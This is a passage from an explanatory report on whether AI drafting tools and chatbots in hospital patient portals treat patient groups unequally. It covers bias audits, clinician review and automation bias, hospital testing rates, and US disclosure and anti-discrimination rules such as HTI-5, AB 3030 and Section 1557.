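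*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes a test that changes the patient's demographics, language style or emotional tone in a question. The model answers the original and altered versions five times each, and the test counts a "bias event" if the most common answer changes. Repetition reduces some of the random variation, but the test doesn't check whether a harmless rewording would also change the answer, so some of these events may have nothing to do with bias.

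In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Sakib, Chisty and Zhang (2026) scored three models on 48 health topics and report scores 13.8 percent lower for chronic conditions, which are more common among older people and minorities. They call this "condition-based algorithmic discrimination." The result is weak evidence of inequity, because they didn't compare any groups of patients and their software doesn't count "myocardial infarction" as a match for "heart attack." The idea is still reasonable, since weak answers about diabetes would do most harm to the groups with the most diabetes.

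### Should the hospital use the tool at all?

A tool can pass a bias audit and still make care less equal. For example, a health system might install a chatbot in its Medicaid clinics and keep nurses on the phones everywhere else. Even if the chatbot answered all its users equally well, Medicaid patients would get a chatbot where other patients get a nurse, and comparing the chatbot's answers would not reveal that inequity.

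*Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* (Okwei, 2026) lists safeguards that cover this broader area, based on a review of 29 sources.

| Risk | Some of the recommended safeguards | What a hospital could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access | Keep phone and in-person routes open; lend devices | Use by income, race, age and location |
| Biased output | Audit by race, gender and income | Error rates for each group |
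| Loss of privacy | Let patients opt out; set up community data councils | Opt-in rates for each group |
| No accountability | Put community members on ethics committees; review equity before buying | Share of harm reports resolved |
| Untrained staff | Teach clinicians about AI and developers about health equity | Share of staff trained |

The list covers some questions about the drafting tool that an audit doesn't. The hospital would have to check that waits don't grow for patients who phone, and decide how clinicians use any time the tool saves. They may well deserve to go home earlier, but the saved time would narrow the gap in replies only if they spent it answering the messages that now wait longest.

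Okwei presents the list as a practical aid, but it is hard to know how well it works. Only 12 of the 29 sources were empirical studies, and few studies of any kind have measured whether a disparity shrank. Okwei calls for research into which oversight structures improve equity. Some of the measures can also be met without helping anyone, since a hospital can train all its staff and still send worse messages to Medicaid patients than to others.

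One reason to consult patients is that they notice harms that professionals overlook. *DisaBench* (2026) is a general test of language models that researchers developed partly through five workshops with more than 100 disabled people. The harms they identified include advice to hide one's disability, a pitying tone and unsolicited health advice. A physician might rate a draft with extra health tips as thorough, while a wheelchair user who only asked for a refill might find them insulting and be less inclined to write again.

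Google's team involved the public less. Consumers rated answers, three each, but experts and physicians shaped the definition of bias they were rating against.

Asking people to provoke a model into insulting their own group can also harm them. Kim, Lim and Jo (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, worked with 20 South Koreans who face prejudice because they attended less prestigious colleges. Testing the models gave participants a sense of agency, but the researchers warn that such projects must protect participants' psychological well-being. A hospital that recruits patients for this work should at least pay them and let them stop whenever they want.

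### Which hospitals test for bias

The national figures on bias testing cover predictive AI, which produces risk scores, such as the chance that a patient will return to the hospital. Nong and colleagues found in 2023 data that 61 percent of US hospitals using such models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own patients and 44 percent had evaluated them for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that testing was more likely at hospitals that built their own models than at those that used their records vendor's, and more likely at hospitals with higher profit margins.

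In 2024, 57 percent of hospitals with predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for bias, according to newer figures from ONC, the US government's health IT office. Another 17 percent had tested some or a few.

| Hospitals that tested all or most of their predictive models | For bias, 2023 | For bias, 2024 | For accuracy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users of predictive AI | 44% | 57% | 71% |
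| Members of a hospital system | 46% | 62% | 76% |
| Independent hospitals | 30% | 31% | 41% |
| Customers of the largest records vendor | 45% | 64% | 80% |
| Customers of other vendors | 42% | 45% | 52% |
| Critical access hospitals (small and remote) | 41% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all the progress was at hospitals that belong to a system or use the largest vendor's software. Independent hospitals hardly changed, so the gap between them and system members grew from 16 points to 31 in one year.

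Even these numbers may make the testing look better than it is, because hospitals report on themselves and nobody checks how good the tests are. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's IT, and 21 percent of them didn't know whether their hospital had tested its models for bias. Three quarters of hospitals also said that more than one person or committee was accountable for evaluating AI, and a quarter named four. Sharing responsibility may help more people notice a problem, but each may assume that someone else is dealing with it.

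There are no comparable figures for language models. Richwine and colleagues report how many hospitals used generative AI in 2025 but not how many tested it for bias. Hospitals' experience with risk scores only partly applies, because they can check a score against what later happened to the patient, whereas someone has to read a draft and judge it. Everson and colleagues found that, of the hospitals that used predictive models but didn't consistently test them for accuracy or bias or monitor them, 28 percent were already using generative AI in 2024. Of the hospitals that did all three, 40 percent were already using it and another 40 percent planned to within a year, so some of the most careful hospitals may have been waiting.

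A small hospital is more likely to lack someone who can design the test and get the vendor to fix the problems it reveals than to lack the time to read the drafts. Google's physicians typically took about a minute per item, so each rater could get through the 800 drafts in the earlier example in about 15 hours, or somewhat longer if they had to consult a chart.

Developers could do more of this work, but often leave it out of their published evaluations. Okwei cites a review in which only 5 of 84 studies of decision tools for surgery included any equity analysis. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a triage system that was right for 78.5 percent of adults and 67.1 percent of children, with no analysis by race or income. Google didn't fully apply its own toolbox to its later diagnostic chatbot. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial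 intelligence* acknowledges that its evaluation had limited ability to detect bias, and describes recent frameworks as a starting point for future work.

### Do audits narrow gaps?

An audit can easily be too small to detect differences between groups. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* includes an equity analysis, rightly labeled exploratory, in which one dataset had one Asian and two Black participants. If a tool makes errors in 15 percent of one group's drafts and 10 percent of another's, a hospital would need about 680 drafts from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A clinic with 40 Somali-speaking patients may never get that many. It could pool its data with other clinics or write artificial messages, though the artificial ones may not reflect how its patients write.

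Checks on live drafts also require information about the patients, such as their preferred language. If a patient's record lacks it, their drafts are left out of the comparison. The clinic may well communicate worst with the patients whose records have gaps, in which case the results would look better than they should.

Many audits also test a different setup from the one patients encounter. Google's researchers used a fixed prompt and took one answer per question, without a patient's chart. Hospitals add their own instructions, and Mardian and Liu found that even one extra sentence can change a model's answers. A vendor's audit of its standard product may therefore be a poor guide to how a hospital's customized version behaves.

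A hospital can find a problem and do nothing about it. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible AI that covers bias reduction and safety monitoring, but it is voluntary (HIT Consultant, 2026). The national surveys don't record what the tests found or whether anyone changed a tool as a result.

The best-known audit that led to a measured improvement examined a predictive model. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that used past spending as a stand-in for need when selecting patients for extra help with chronic illness. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, they had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. The researchers worked with the developer to have the software predict health as well as cost, and their measure of bias fell by 84 percent in the developer's data. This change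 in scores doesn't show that patients' care became more equal.

No one appears to have published a similar result for a language model in clinical communication. It would be harder to get. Obermeyer's team could compare each score with how ill the patient was, but a reply to a worried patient can't be checked against a measure like that. Researchers can still measure whether a digital tool narrows a gap between groups of patients. Okwei describes a trial in which cancer patients reported symptoms to an automated system and clinicians followed up. Symptoms eased more than with usual care, and the reduction was larger for non-White and lower-income patients.

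## Does a clinician's review stop unequal or harmful messages?

Hospitals that can't properly audit a drafting tool can still require clinician review, in which a health professional checks AI output before it reaches the patient. Reviewers see every draft that goes out, not just the occasional sample that an audit covers. But they are also trying to clear their inboxes, which gives them a reason to approve drafts quickly.

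The workflow has four steps:

1. A patient sends a message through the portal.
2. The model receives the message, usually with some details from the patient's chart, and writes a draft.
3. A clinician opens the message, sees the draft, and either starts from it or starts a blank reply.
4. The clinician edits the text and sends it. If the clinician started from a blank reply, the patient never sees the draft.

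### What a reviewer can and can't see

A reviewer can catch a mistake that shows in a single message, such as a wrong dose or an invented test result. An omission is harder to notice, because the reviewer has to think of the missing advice themselves. The reviewer also can't tell whether the model would have written a better draft for another patient.

Clinicians who review only their own messages will find it very hard to spot patterns across patients. Suppose a tool leaves out urgent advice in 2 percent of drafts for fluent English speakers and 4 percent of drafts for patients with limited English proficiency. Each week, a doctor reviews 20 drafts for fluent speakers and 5 for patients with limited English. Over 50 weeks, the doctor sees about 20 omissions in 1,000 drafts for fluent speakers and 10 in 250 drafts for patients with limited English. Even a doctor who caught every omission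 might conclude from these counts that the tool fails fluent speakers more often.

Reviewers may also share the model's bias. In Boston, short messages without a greeting were less likely to reach the doctor. Staff who tend not to pass on such messages might see nothing wrong with a draft reply that has little detail.

### Drafts in live use

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, only 7 of them in live practice. All seven tested Epic's tool running on GPT-4, which is now an old model. On average, clinicians used no more than 20 percent of the drafts, though use reached 35.8 percent in a later phase of one study. In that study, clinicians used only 2.6 percent of drafts with little or no editing. Few patients in it can have received unedited model text, so the study provides little evidence about the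 harm or benefit of such text.

In the pilots, the drafts also did not clearly save time. In one, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading messages, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. They kept the drafts' pleasantries but made substantive edits. Clinicians in several pilots nevertheless felt the drafts made their work easier.

A later study at NYU Langone did find that clinicians replied slightly faster with drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analyzed how 75 health professionals used drafts over ten months. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, they started from the draft 19.4 percent of the time. The median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without one. Clinicians chose when to use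 a draft and may have done so for simpler messages, so the draft itself may have saved less than 24 seconds.

Drafts that nobody uses can easily cancel out this saving. In every 100 replies, about 19 start from a draft and save roughly 460 seconds in total. Clinicians lose all of that time if they spend six seconds on each of the other 81 drafts. The tool also wrote drafts for the 80 percent of messages that got no reply. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, the researchers estimate that reading a draft adds 135 percent to the time it takes to read the patient's message alone. For a message that takes 20 seconds to read, that is another 27 seconds.

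Hospitals buy the tool to save time and call it safe because a clinician checks every draft, but the clinicians who check most carefully save the least time.

### What the drafts get wrong

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) draws on 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care teams at a rural health system. Clinicians wrote the replies in those conversations, although Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* presents the research as a study of a portal that already uses AI. The researchers trained models on about 144,000 of the conversations, then generated drafts for 700 test cases and compared them with clinicians' replies. Their hospital network did not allow them to use the models for live messages.

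The drafts often missed the clinical context. For example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to change her diet because of the medication, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. More generally, the models gave explanations and recommendations when clinicians would have asked a question first.

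| Share of replies that include it | Clinicians | Models with a basic prompt | Models with a prompt describing good replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 26% |
| Question about medication | 30% | 5% | 13% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 94% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 79% |

These figures are averages for three small open models. The best models in the study, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, would reduce clinicians' editing by an estimated 25 to 26 percent. Using another clinician's reply as the draft would reduce it by 24 percent, so much of the editing reflects differences between clinicians rather than mistakes by the model.

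The missing questions could still matter for equity. A patient who writes three paragraphs may have already answered the doctor's questions, but one who writes "stomach still bad" has not. If the draft includes no questions and the reviewer approves it, the second patient gets advice based on a guess. Seegmiller and colleagues didn't test whether the drafts served some patients worse than others.

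Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, examined drafts from live use at Stanford. One physician found at least one error in 57 of 100 drafts. The error rate across all drafts is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately included many that an automated checker had flagged. Errors of clinical reasoning appeared in 54 drafts, and bias or stigmatizing language in only 2. The physician read each draft on its own, so this last count can't include bias that appears only in comparisons between drafts for different patients.

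### How often reviewers miss errors

The most direct test of clinician review is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors, and checked whether the physicians fixed the errors before "sending" the replies. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician addressed all four. Some of the errors had serious safety implications, according to Medical Economics. Yet 90 percent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75 percent agreed that they were safe to use.

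With only twenty physicians and four faulty drafts, the study can't give a precise rate of missed errors. The physicians didn't know the patients, which made errors harder to spot, but they also weren't under pressure from other patients waiting to be seen. The study also had no comparison group of physicians writing replies from scratch, who would have made mistakes too. Even so, the physicians' review missed most of the errors in this test, so it is a weak safeguard to rely on alone.

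Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it, probably explains part of this result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

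Training physicians to use AI doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group chose the right diagnosis 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent in the other group. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases fell by about 29 points. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the drop among those who read the faulty advice may have been larger.

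Having the model explain itself isn't a reliable remedy either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. People also defer more when a suggestion is harder to check. That is a problem for portal messages, because checking a draft properly can mean opening the chart.

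Two studies suggest that clinicians don't simply accept what an AI writes. Google's *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) had an AI system interview actors playing patients, then had physicians review its notes and its messages to the patients. It reports that the physicians consistently corrected made-up details. However, reviewing was their assigned task, and the finding comes from a qualitative evaluation that gives no rate of missed errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which software could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

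### Better drafts and automated checkers

Newer models may make review less important by making fewer errors. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated draft replies to 51 patient messages without knowing which system wrote them. Epic's drafts scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.39 and seemed much easier to edit. The study didn't establish whether the Gemini drafts were safer.

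Better drafts could leave patients better off even though reviewers may well pay less attention to them. In a cancer care simulation that Hu and colleagues cite, about 7 percent of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If reviewers miss two thirds of those drafts, about 4.7 of every 100 messages sent are dangerous. If a better model cut the rate to 2 percent and less attentive reviewers missed 90 percent of the dangerous drafts, the figure would fall to 1.8. These figures are averages, however, and the remaining errors could be concentrated among patients whose messages the model interprets least accurately.

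A second model can also check drafts before the clinician sees them. The Stanford team built such a checker and gave it as many as five similar past messages, along with the clinicians' replies. It found 59 of the 102 specific errors that the physician had labeled, compared with 30 when it had no past replies. But 75 of its 134 flags didn't match the physician's labels, and a clinician who gets that many false alarms may start ignoring them.

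Unlike a clinician, a checker can read every draft in the hospital, so staff could compare its flags across groups of patients. But past replies are a questionable standard for detecting unequal ones, because if a clinic has always sent Medicaid patients less detailed replies, the checker will classify another one as normal.

### Does AI advice change clinicians' own bias?

Clinicians may treat patients unequally even without a model, and good advice from one might correct this. But the advice might also worsen the inequality if clinicians followed it for some patients and overruled it for others.

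*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 US physicians. Each watched a video of an actor playing a patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to see a White man and half to see a Black woman, and both actors read the same script. The physicians answered four questions about the patient's risk and treatment. After each answer, they got advice from GPT-4 and could change it.

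| Average accuracy | White male patient | Black female patient | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4's advice | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
| After GPT-4's advice | 65% | 80% | 15 points |

The physicians' accuracy improved by about 18 points in both groups, and the gap between the groups hardly changed. The physicians had started out more accurate with the Black woman, the opposite of what an earlier study with the same videos had found. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching, or that physicians' bias isn't consistent.

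The trial is mildly reassuring, since the physicians followed good advice about equally for both patients. But it had 25 physicians per group and a single case, so it could have missed a sizable difference. No group answered twice without AI, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look.

The trial can't show what happens when the advice itself is biased. For the first two questions, every physician saw the same prepared answer, whichever patient they had watched. On the first question, only 12 percent of physicians initially chose the right answer, which was to give aspirin and refer the patient to the emergency department. Much of the overall improvement came from this question. When the researchers repeated the prompt in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two to three days instead. Physicians who are this willing to follow good advice could also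 follow worse advice, including advice that is worse for only some patients.

In the cancer care simulation, physicians' replies became more consistent with one another when they worked from AI drafts. This could narrow a gap caused by differences between doctors, but it could also spread the model's tendencies to every doctor's replies.

### Is the review itself unequal?

A clinician's review can reduce harm overall and still widen the gap between groups. In this hypothetical example, a model leaves out urgent advice twice as often for group B as for group A.

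| Messages without the urgent advice | Group A | Group B | Gap | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.0 points | 2.0 |
| Reviewers catch a third of omissions in both groups | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.0 points | 2.0 |
| Reviewers catch half for A and a fifth for B | 1.5% | 4.8% | 3.3 points | 3.2 |

When clinicians review messages equally well for both groups, fewer patients in each group are harmed, but group B's rate of harm is still twice group A's. When they review one group's messages better than the other's, the gap widens on both measures, although both groups are still safer than without review.

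Review may itself be unequal. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinics with more minority and Medicaid patients may be short of staff, and a reviewer with less time per message will presumably catch fewer errors. Patients may also get different types of reviewers. TechTarget reports that AI drafts at NYU allowed support staff to handle more messages, and nurses at Boston Medical Center already answered Black patients' messages more often than White patients'. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees accept wrong AI advice more often. But nobody has compared nurses and physicians as reviewers of portal drafts, and an experienced triage nurse could easily do better than a hurried doctor.

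Reviewers may also overlook a problem because it doesn't affect them. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), 16 primary care physicians rated AI drafts and replies by health professionals. They rated the AI drafts higher for communication style and empathy, although the drafts were longer, more complex and less readable. Fierce Healthcare's *AI-generated messages to patients on par with clinicians* reports the researchers' warning that physicians might prefer complex drafts that burden patients with low health literacy or limited English. A doctor who easily understands "discontinue if symptoms are refractory" may not think to change it.

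No deployment study appears to have reported draft use, editing or reply quality by patient group. Hu and colleagues' summary of the 23 studies lists no results by patients' race, language or insurance. The NYU researchers compared physicians with support staff but did not compare patient groups. Okwei found almost no studies of patient outcomes when clinics use language models to communicate in several languages.

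Hospitals already have much of the data needed to study how clinicians review drafts for different patients. The records system logs when a clinician starts from a draft, and a hospital can compare the draft with the final reply and link both to the patient's language and insurance. If clinicians made fewer edits to drafts for Medicaid patients, the drafts might be better, or the clinicians might be checking them less. Blind ratings of a sample of final replies would help hospitals tell which.

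### Chatbots that answer patients directly

When a chatbot answers a patient, no clinician checks the answer first. The patient has to judge it, and may be asking because they don't understand the subject.

Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues (2026), in *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, tested an assistant from Epic that explains test results. In a test version of the portal, 131 patients asked it about their own results. They found it easy to use, and 77 percent said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. Patients without a college degree rated their likelihood of reusing it about half a point higher than graduates did, on a five-point scale. The researchers think this suggests the tool could help underserved patients. But 82 percent of participants had a degree, so the finding depends on about 23 people without one.

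The study can't show whether the assistant's answers were right, because team members checked some at the start but then neither logged them nor reviewed them systematically for errors or unsafe advice. One patient whose report described several colon polyps asked how worried to be. Tai-Seale and colleagues note that one polyp was benign but large enough to need continued monitoring, and that the patient would have benefited from knowing what else to ask. A clinician might have mentioned the monitoring without being asked.

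Epic has since introduced automated tests of the assistant's answers. A model plays thousands of patients who differ in age, literacy and health literacy, a second model grades the answers, and people periodically audit the grades. This can reveal patterns across groups that a clinician reading one message at a time would miss. But the simulated patients with low literacy are a model's imitation, and real patients may leave out details that the model would include.

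## What do disclosure rules and anti-discrimination law require?

Hospitals mostly decide for themselves whether to audit a language model and how carefully clinicians review its drafts. Laws can require more of hospitals or their suppliers, either by prohibiting discrimination or by requiring disclosure. Disclosure can mean telling hospitals how a vendor built and tested a tool, so that they can refuse to buy one that was never tested in Spanish, for example. It can also mean telling patients that AI wrote a message, which lets them ask for a person but doesn't let them do much about the tool.

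### Model cards for hospitals

A model card is a standard description of an AI tool that covers its purpose, data, testing and known limits. Since January 2025, vendors of certified health records software in the United States have had to provide a model card for every predictive tool they supply with the software. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all acute care hospitals outside the federal system use certified software, according to the California Department of Justice (2026).

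*Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide for vendors by ONC, the federal health IT office, lists the card's 31 entries, which the rule calls source attributes. Vendors could mark some as unavailable.

| What the card covers | Entries | Entries a vendor could mark as unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and type of output | 4 | 0 |
| Intended use, patients and users | 4 | 0 |
| Known risks and uses to avoid | 2 | 0 |
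| Training data and inputs | 4 | 0 |
| Steps taken to make the output fair | 2 | 0 |
| Testing on outside data | 4 | 4 |
| Measured performance | 5 | 3 |
| Monitoring after launch | 4 | 2 |
| Updates and repeat checks | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 31 | 11 |

The card had three entries for measured fairness, but the vendor had to fill in only the first, which covered test data from the same source as the training data. The other two covered the tool's fairness on data from elsewhere and its fairness at the hospital using it, which are the figures a hospital most needs. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI* explains that a vendor had to add missing information if it later produced any, so a vendor that never ran the tests would have had nothing to add.

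The rule also required vendors to analyze each tool's risks, including unfairness, and to take steps to reduce them.

### Did the rule cover drafting tools?

ONC's rule probably covered many language models used in clinical communication, but vendors decided whether their own products qualified. The rule applied to software that learns from training data and supports decisions with a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis." A model that drafts "please come in today" is making a recommendation in the ordinary sense, while one that turns a doctor's bullet points into polite sentences probably isn't. ONC published examples of tools that would and wouldn't count, but it did not rule on individual products.

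The duty also covered only tools that the vendor supplied as part of its certified product. If a hospital bought a drafting tool from another company, the records vendor didn't have to fill in a card for it, even if the drafts appeared inside the vendor's software. This exclusion probably mattered less for AI drafts than the vague definition did, since most hospitals that generate portal messages with AI use only their records vendor's tool. A chatbot that patients use at home isn't part of a certified records system, so it didn't need a card.

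### Why the model card is going

ONC proposed dropping the card in December 2025 and dropped it in the HTI-5 rule, published on October 28, 2026. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for a few amendments that follow on January 1, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The card was therefore still required in early December. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that HTI-5 also ends the duty to manage risks. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed only 14.

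The California letter lists the four reasons ONC gave in its proposal:

- Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards. ONC said it had seen no public evidence that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened or edited an entry.
- The savings and other benefits that ONC had predicted had not appeared.
- Technology companies outside the certification program had no such duty.
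- Vendors with less paperwork would innovate more.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC added in the final rule that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but this figure covers all of the rule's cuts, so the saving from dropping model cards must be smaller. The figure also includes savings from every future year. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives an annual saving of $108.1 million and a discount rate of 7 percent, and $108.1 million ÷ 0.07 is about $1.544 billion. The EHR Association (2026), which represents records vendors, welcomed several of the rule's changes in a statement that doesn't mention model cards.

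### Objections to the removal

A large majority of the public comments opposed dropping the card. Some argued that its real readers are a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, not a doctor in the middle of a shift. The old rule's text supports them, because it required access only for "a limited set of identified users" whom the hospital chooses. The fact that few doctors opened a card is therefore weak evidence that the cards were useless. Neglect by purchasing committees would be stronger evidence, but nobody seems to have published figures on that.

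California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected in February 2026. His office had been asking hospitals about commercial decision tools since August 2022. Many hospitals replied that they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was unbiased and knew little about how the vendor had built it. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

Bonta also cited a 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90 percent of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. But this doesn't answer ONC's complaint that nobody used the cards, because people can rate transparency as important without opening one. Bonta's better argument is that ONC should improve the cards if providers find them hard to use. The cards could clearly be improved, since they had 11 optional blanks.

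ONC's reliance on the FDA is unconvincing for drafting tools. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision tools in records software fall outside the FDA's device review. In August 2026, the agency was still asking how it should regulate generative AI (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). In October, provider groups urged it to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

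Hospitals can still ask for the same 31 entries in a purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large health system may well get them, but a small independent hospital has less bargaining power and is less likely to test the tool itself, so the removal will probably hurt its patients most.

### Telling patients that AI wrote the message

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human.

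| Type of communication | Where the notice must appear |
|---|---|
| Letters, emails and similar messages | At the beginning |
| Continuous online chat | On display throughout |
| Audio | Spoken at the start and the end |
| Video | On display throughout |

Messages about appointments, bills and other administrative matters don't need the notice. Neither does any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed.

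The second exemption covers most AI drafts, because hospitals normally have a clinician check them. A clinic in California therefore doesn't have to tell a patient that a model wrote almost all of a reply if a clinician has checked it. One benefit of the exemption is that it gives clinics a reason to keep a clinician involved. But it applies whether the clinician glances at the draft for three seconds or carefully rewrites it, and physicians in the simulation described earlier missed most of the faulty drafts.

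Suppose a doctor approves an English reply and a language model then translates it into Somali, which the doctor can't read. It would be odd to count that approval as a review of the message the patient gets. This patient also has more reason than most to want the notice, which would have to be in Somali too.

Providers who make the disclosure required by AB 3030 are still responsible for the message's content. In a 2025 advisory that the California letter summarizes, Bonta warned that providers could break existing state law by using generative AI to draft patient communications with misleading information, including information based on racial stereotypes.

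A disclosure notice can't show patients that they are being treated unequally, because they see only the replies sent to them. The instructions for reaching a human are probably more useful for equity, if someone answers. Patients in Boston who preferred Spanish already waited longer for a reply, and a phone number with an English-only menu wouldn't help them much.

### What disclosure does to trust

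Experiments suggest that patients like AI-written messages somewhat less when they know AI wrote them. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 people from a patient advisory group at Duke Health in North Carolina. Participants read replies to patient messages about anything from a routine refill to a possible cancer. The researchers varied who wrote each reply and who participants were told wrote it.

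Participants rated their satisfaction with AI-written replies about 0.3 points higher than with human-written ones, on a five-point scale. Telling them that AI had written the reply lowered satisfaction by only about 0.1 points, so hospitals have little reason to avoid disclosure, at least for these participants. But the participants had volunteered to advise a hospital and probably trust it more than most patients do, so the results may not apply to patients in general.

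Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found a clearer penalty in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. They showed 2,280 people identical medical advice labeled as coming from a physician, from AI, or from a physician using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic under both AI labels, and were less willing to follow it. This is a problem for hospitals that want to disclose AI drafts voluntarily, since "AI wrote this and your doctor checked it" is close to the "physician using AI" label.

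Lower trust can help or harm patients. A patient who knows that AI wrote a message might double-check a wrong dose, or might ignore correct advice to go to the emergency room. Disclosure could therefore widen or narrow a gap between groups, depending on which group becomes more cautious and how good the advice is. There is little evidence on this by race, language or education. The most relevant hint is the earlier finding that patients may withhold sensitive information when they know AI is involved. Some groups have more reason than others to worry about where that information goes.

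### Section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, which includes nearly every US hospital. A 2024 rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools," a term that covers any tool a provider uses to support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, providers have had two continuing duties:

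1. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.
2. For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

These duties suit risk scores better than language models. A risk score has a list of inputs that a hospital can check for race, while a language model's input is whatever is in the message and the chart. If the chart gives the patient's race, the duties presumably apply. The California letter cites a Cedars-Sinai study in which two language models left out medication for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder when the case stated the patient's race, but suggested it when the case did not. If a model instead responds to spelling or dialect, it is much less clear that any input "measures" race.

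The first duty also gives vendors and hospitals a reason to delete protected traits from the input, whether or not this makes the output fairer. Bonta's inquiry found hospitals deleting these traits without checking the results. The experiments on removing identity details showed that a diagnosis or a turn of phrase can still reveal who the patient is. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to a tool with these traits removed, but nobody would have a specific duty to check whether it discriminates.

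Several of the disparities in earlier sections are partly or wholly outside the law.

| Trait | Does Section 1557 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Race, age or disability | Yes |
| Sex | Yes, but a court has struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity |
| Limited English proficiency | Yes, through national origin |
| Income, Medicaid coverage or homelessness | No |
| Dialect, spelling or message length | Not in themselves, though a patient could argue that they stand in for race or national origin |

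A hospital could comply fully with Section 1557 without ever examining the effects of homelessness or Medicaid coverage. Homelessness produced some of the largest effects in the counterfactual tests, and Medicaid patients were among those least likely to get a prompt reply in Boston. The law does not cover a company whose chatbot people use at home unless the company receives federal health funding.

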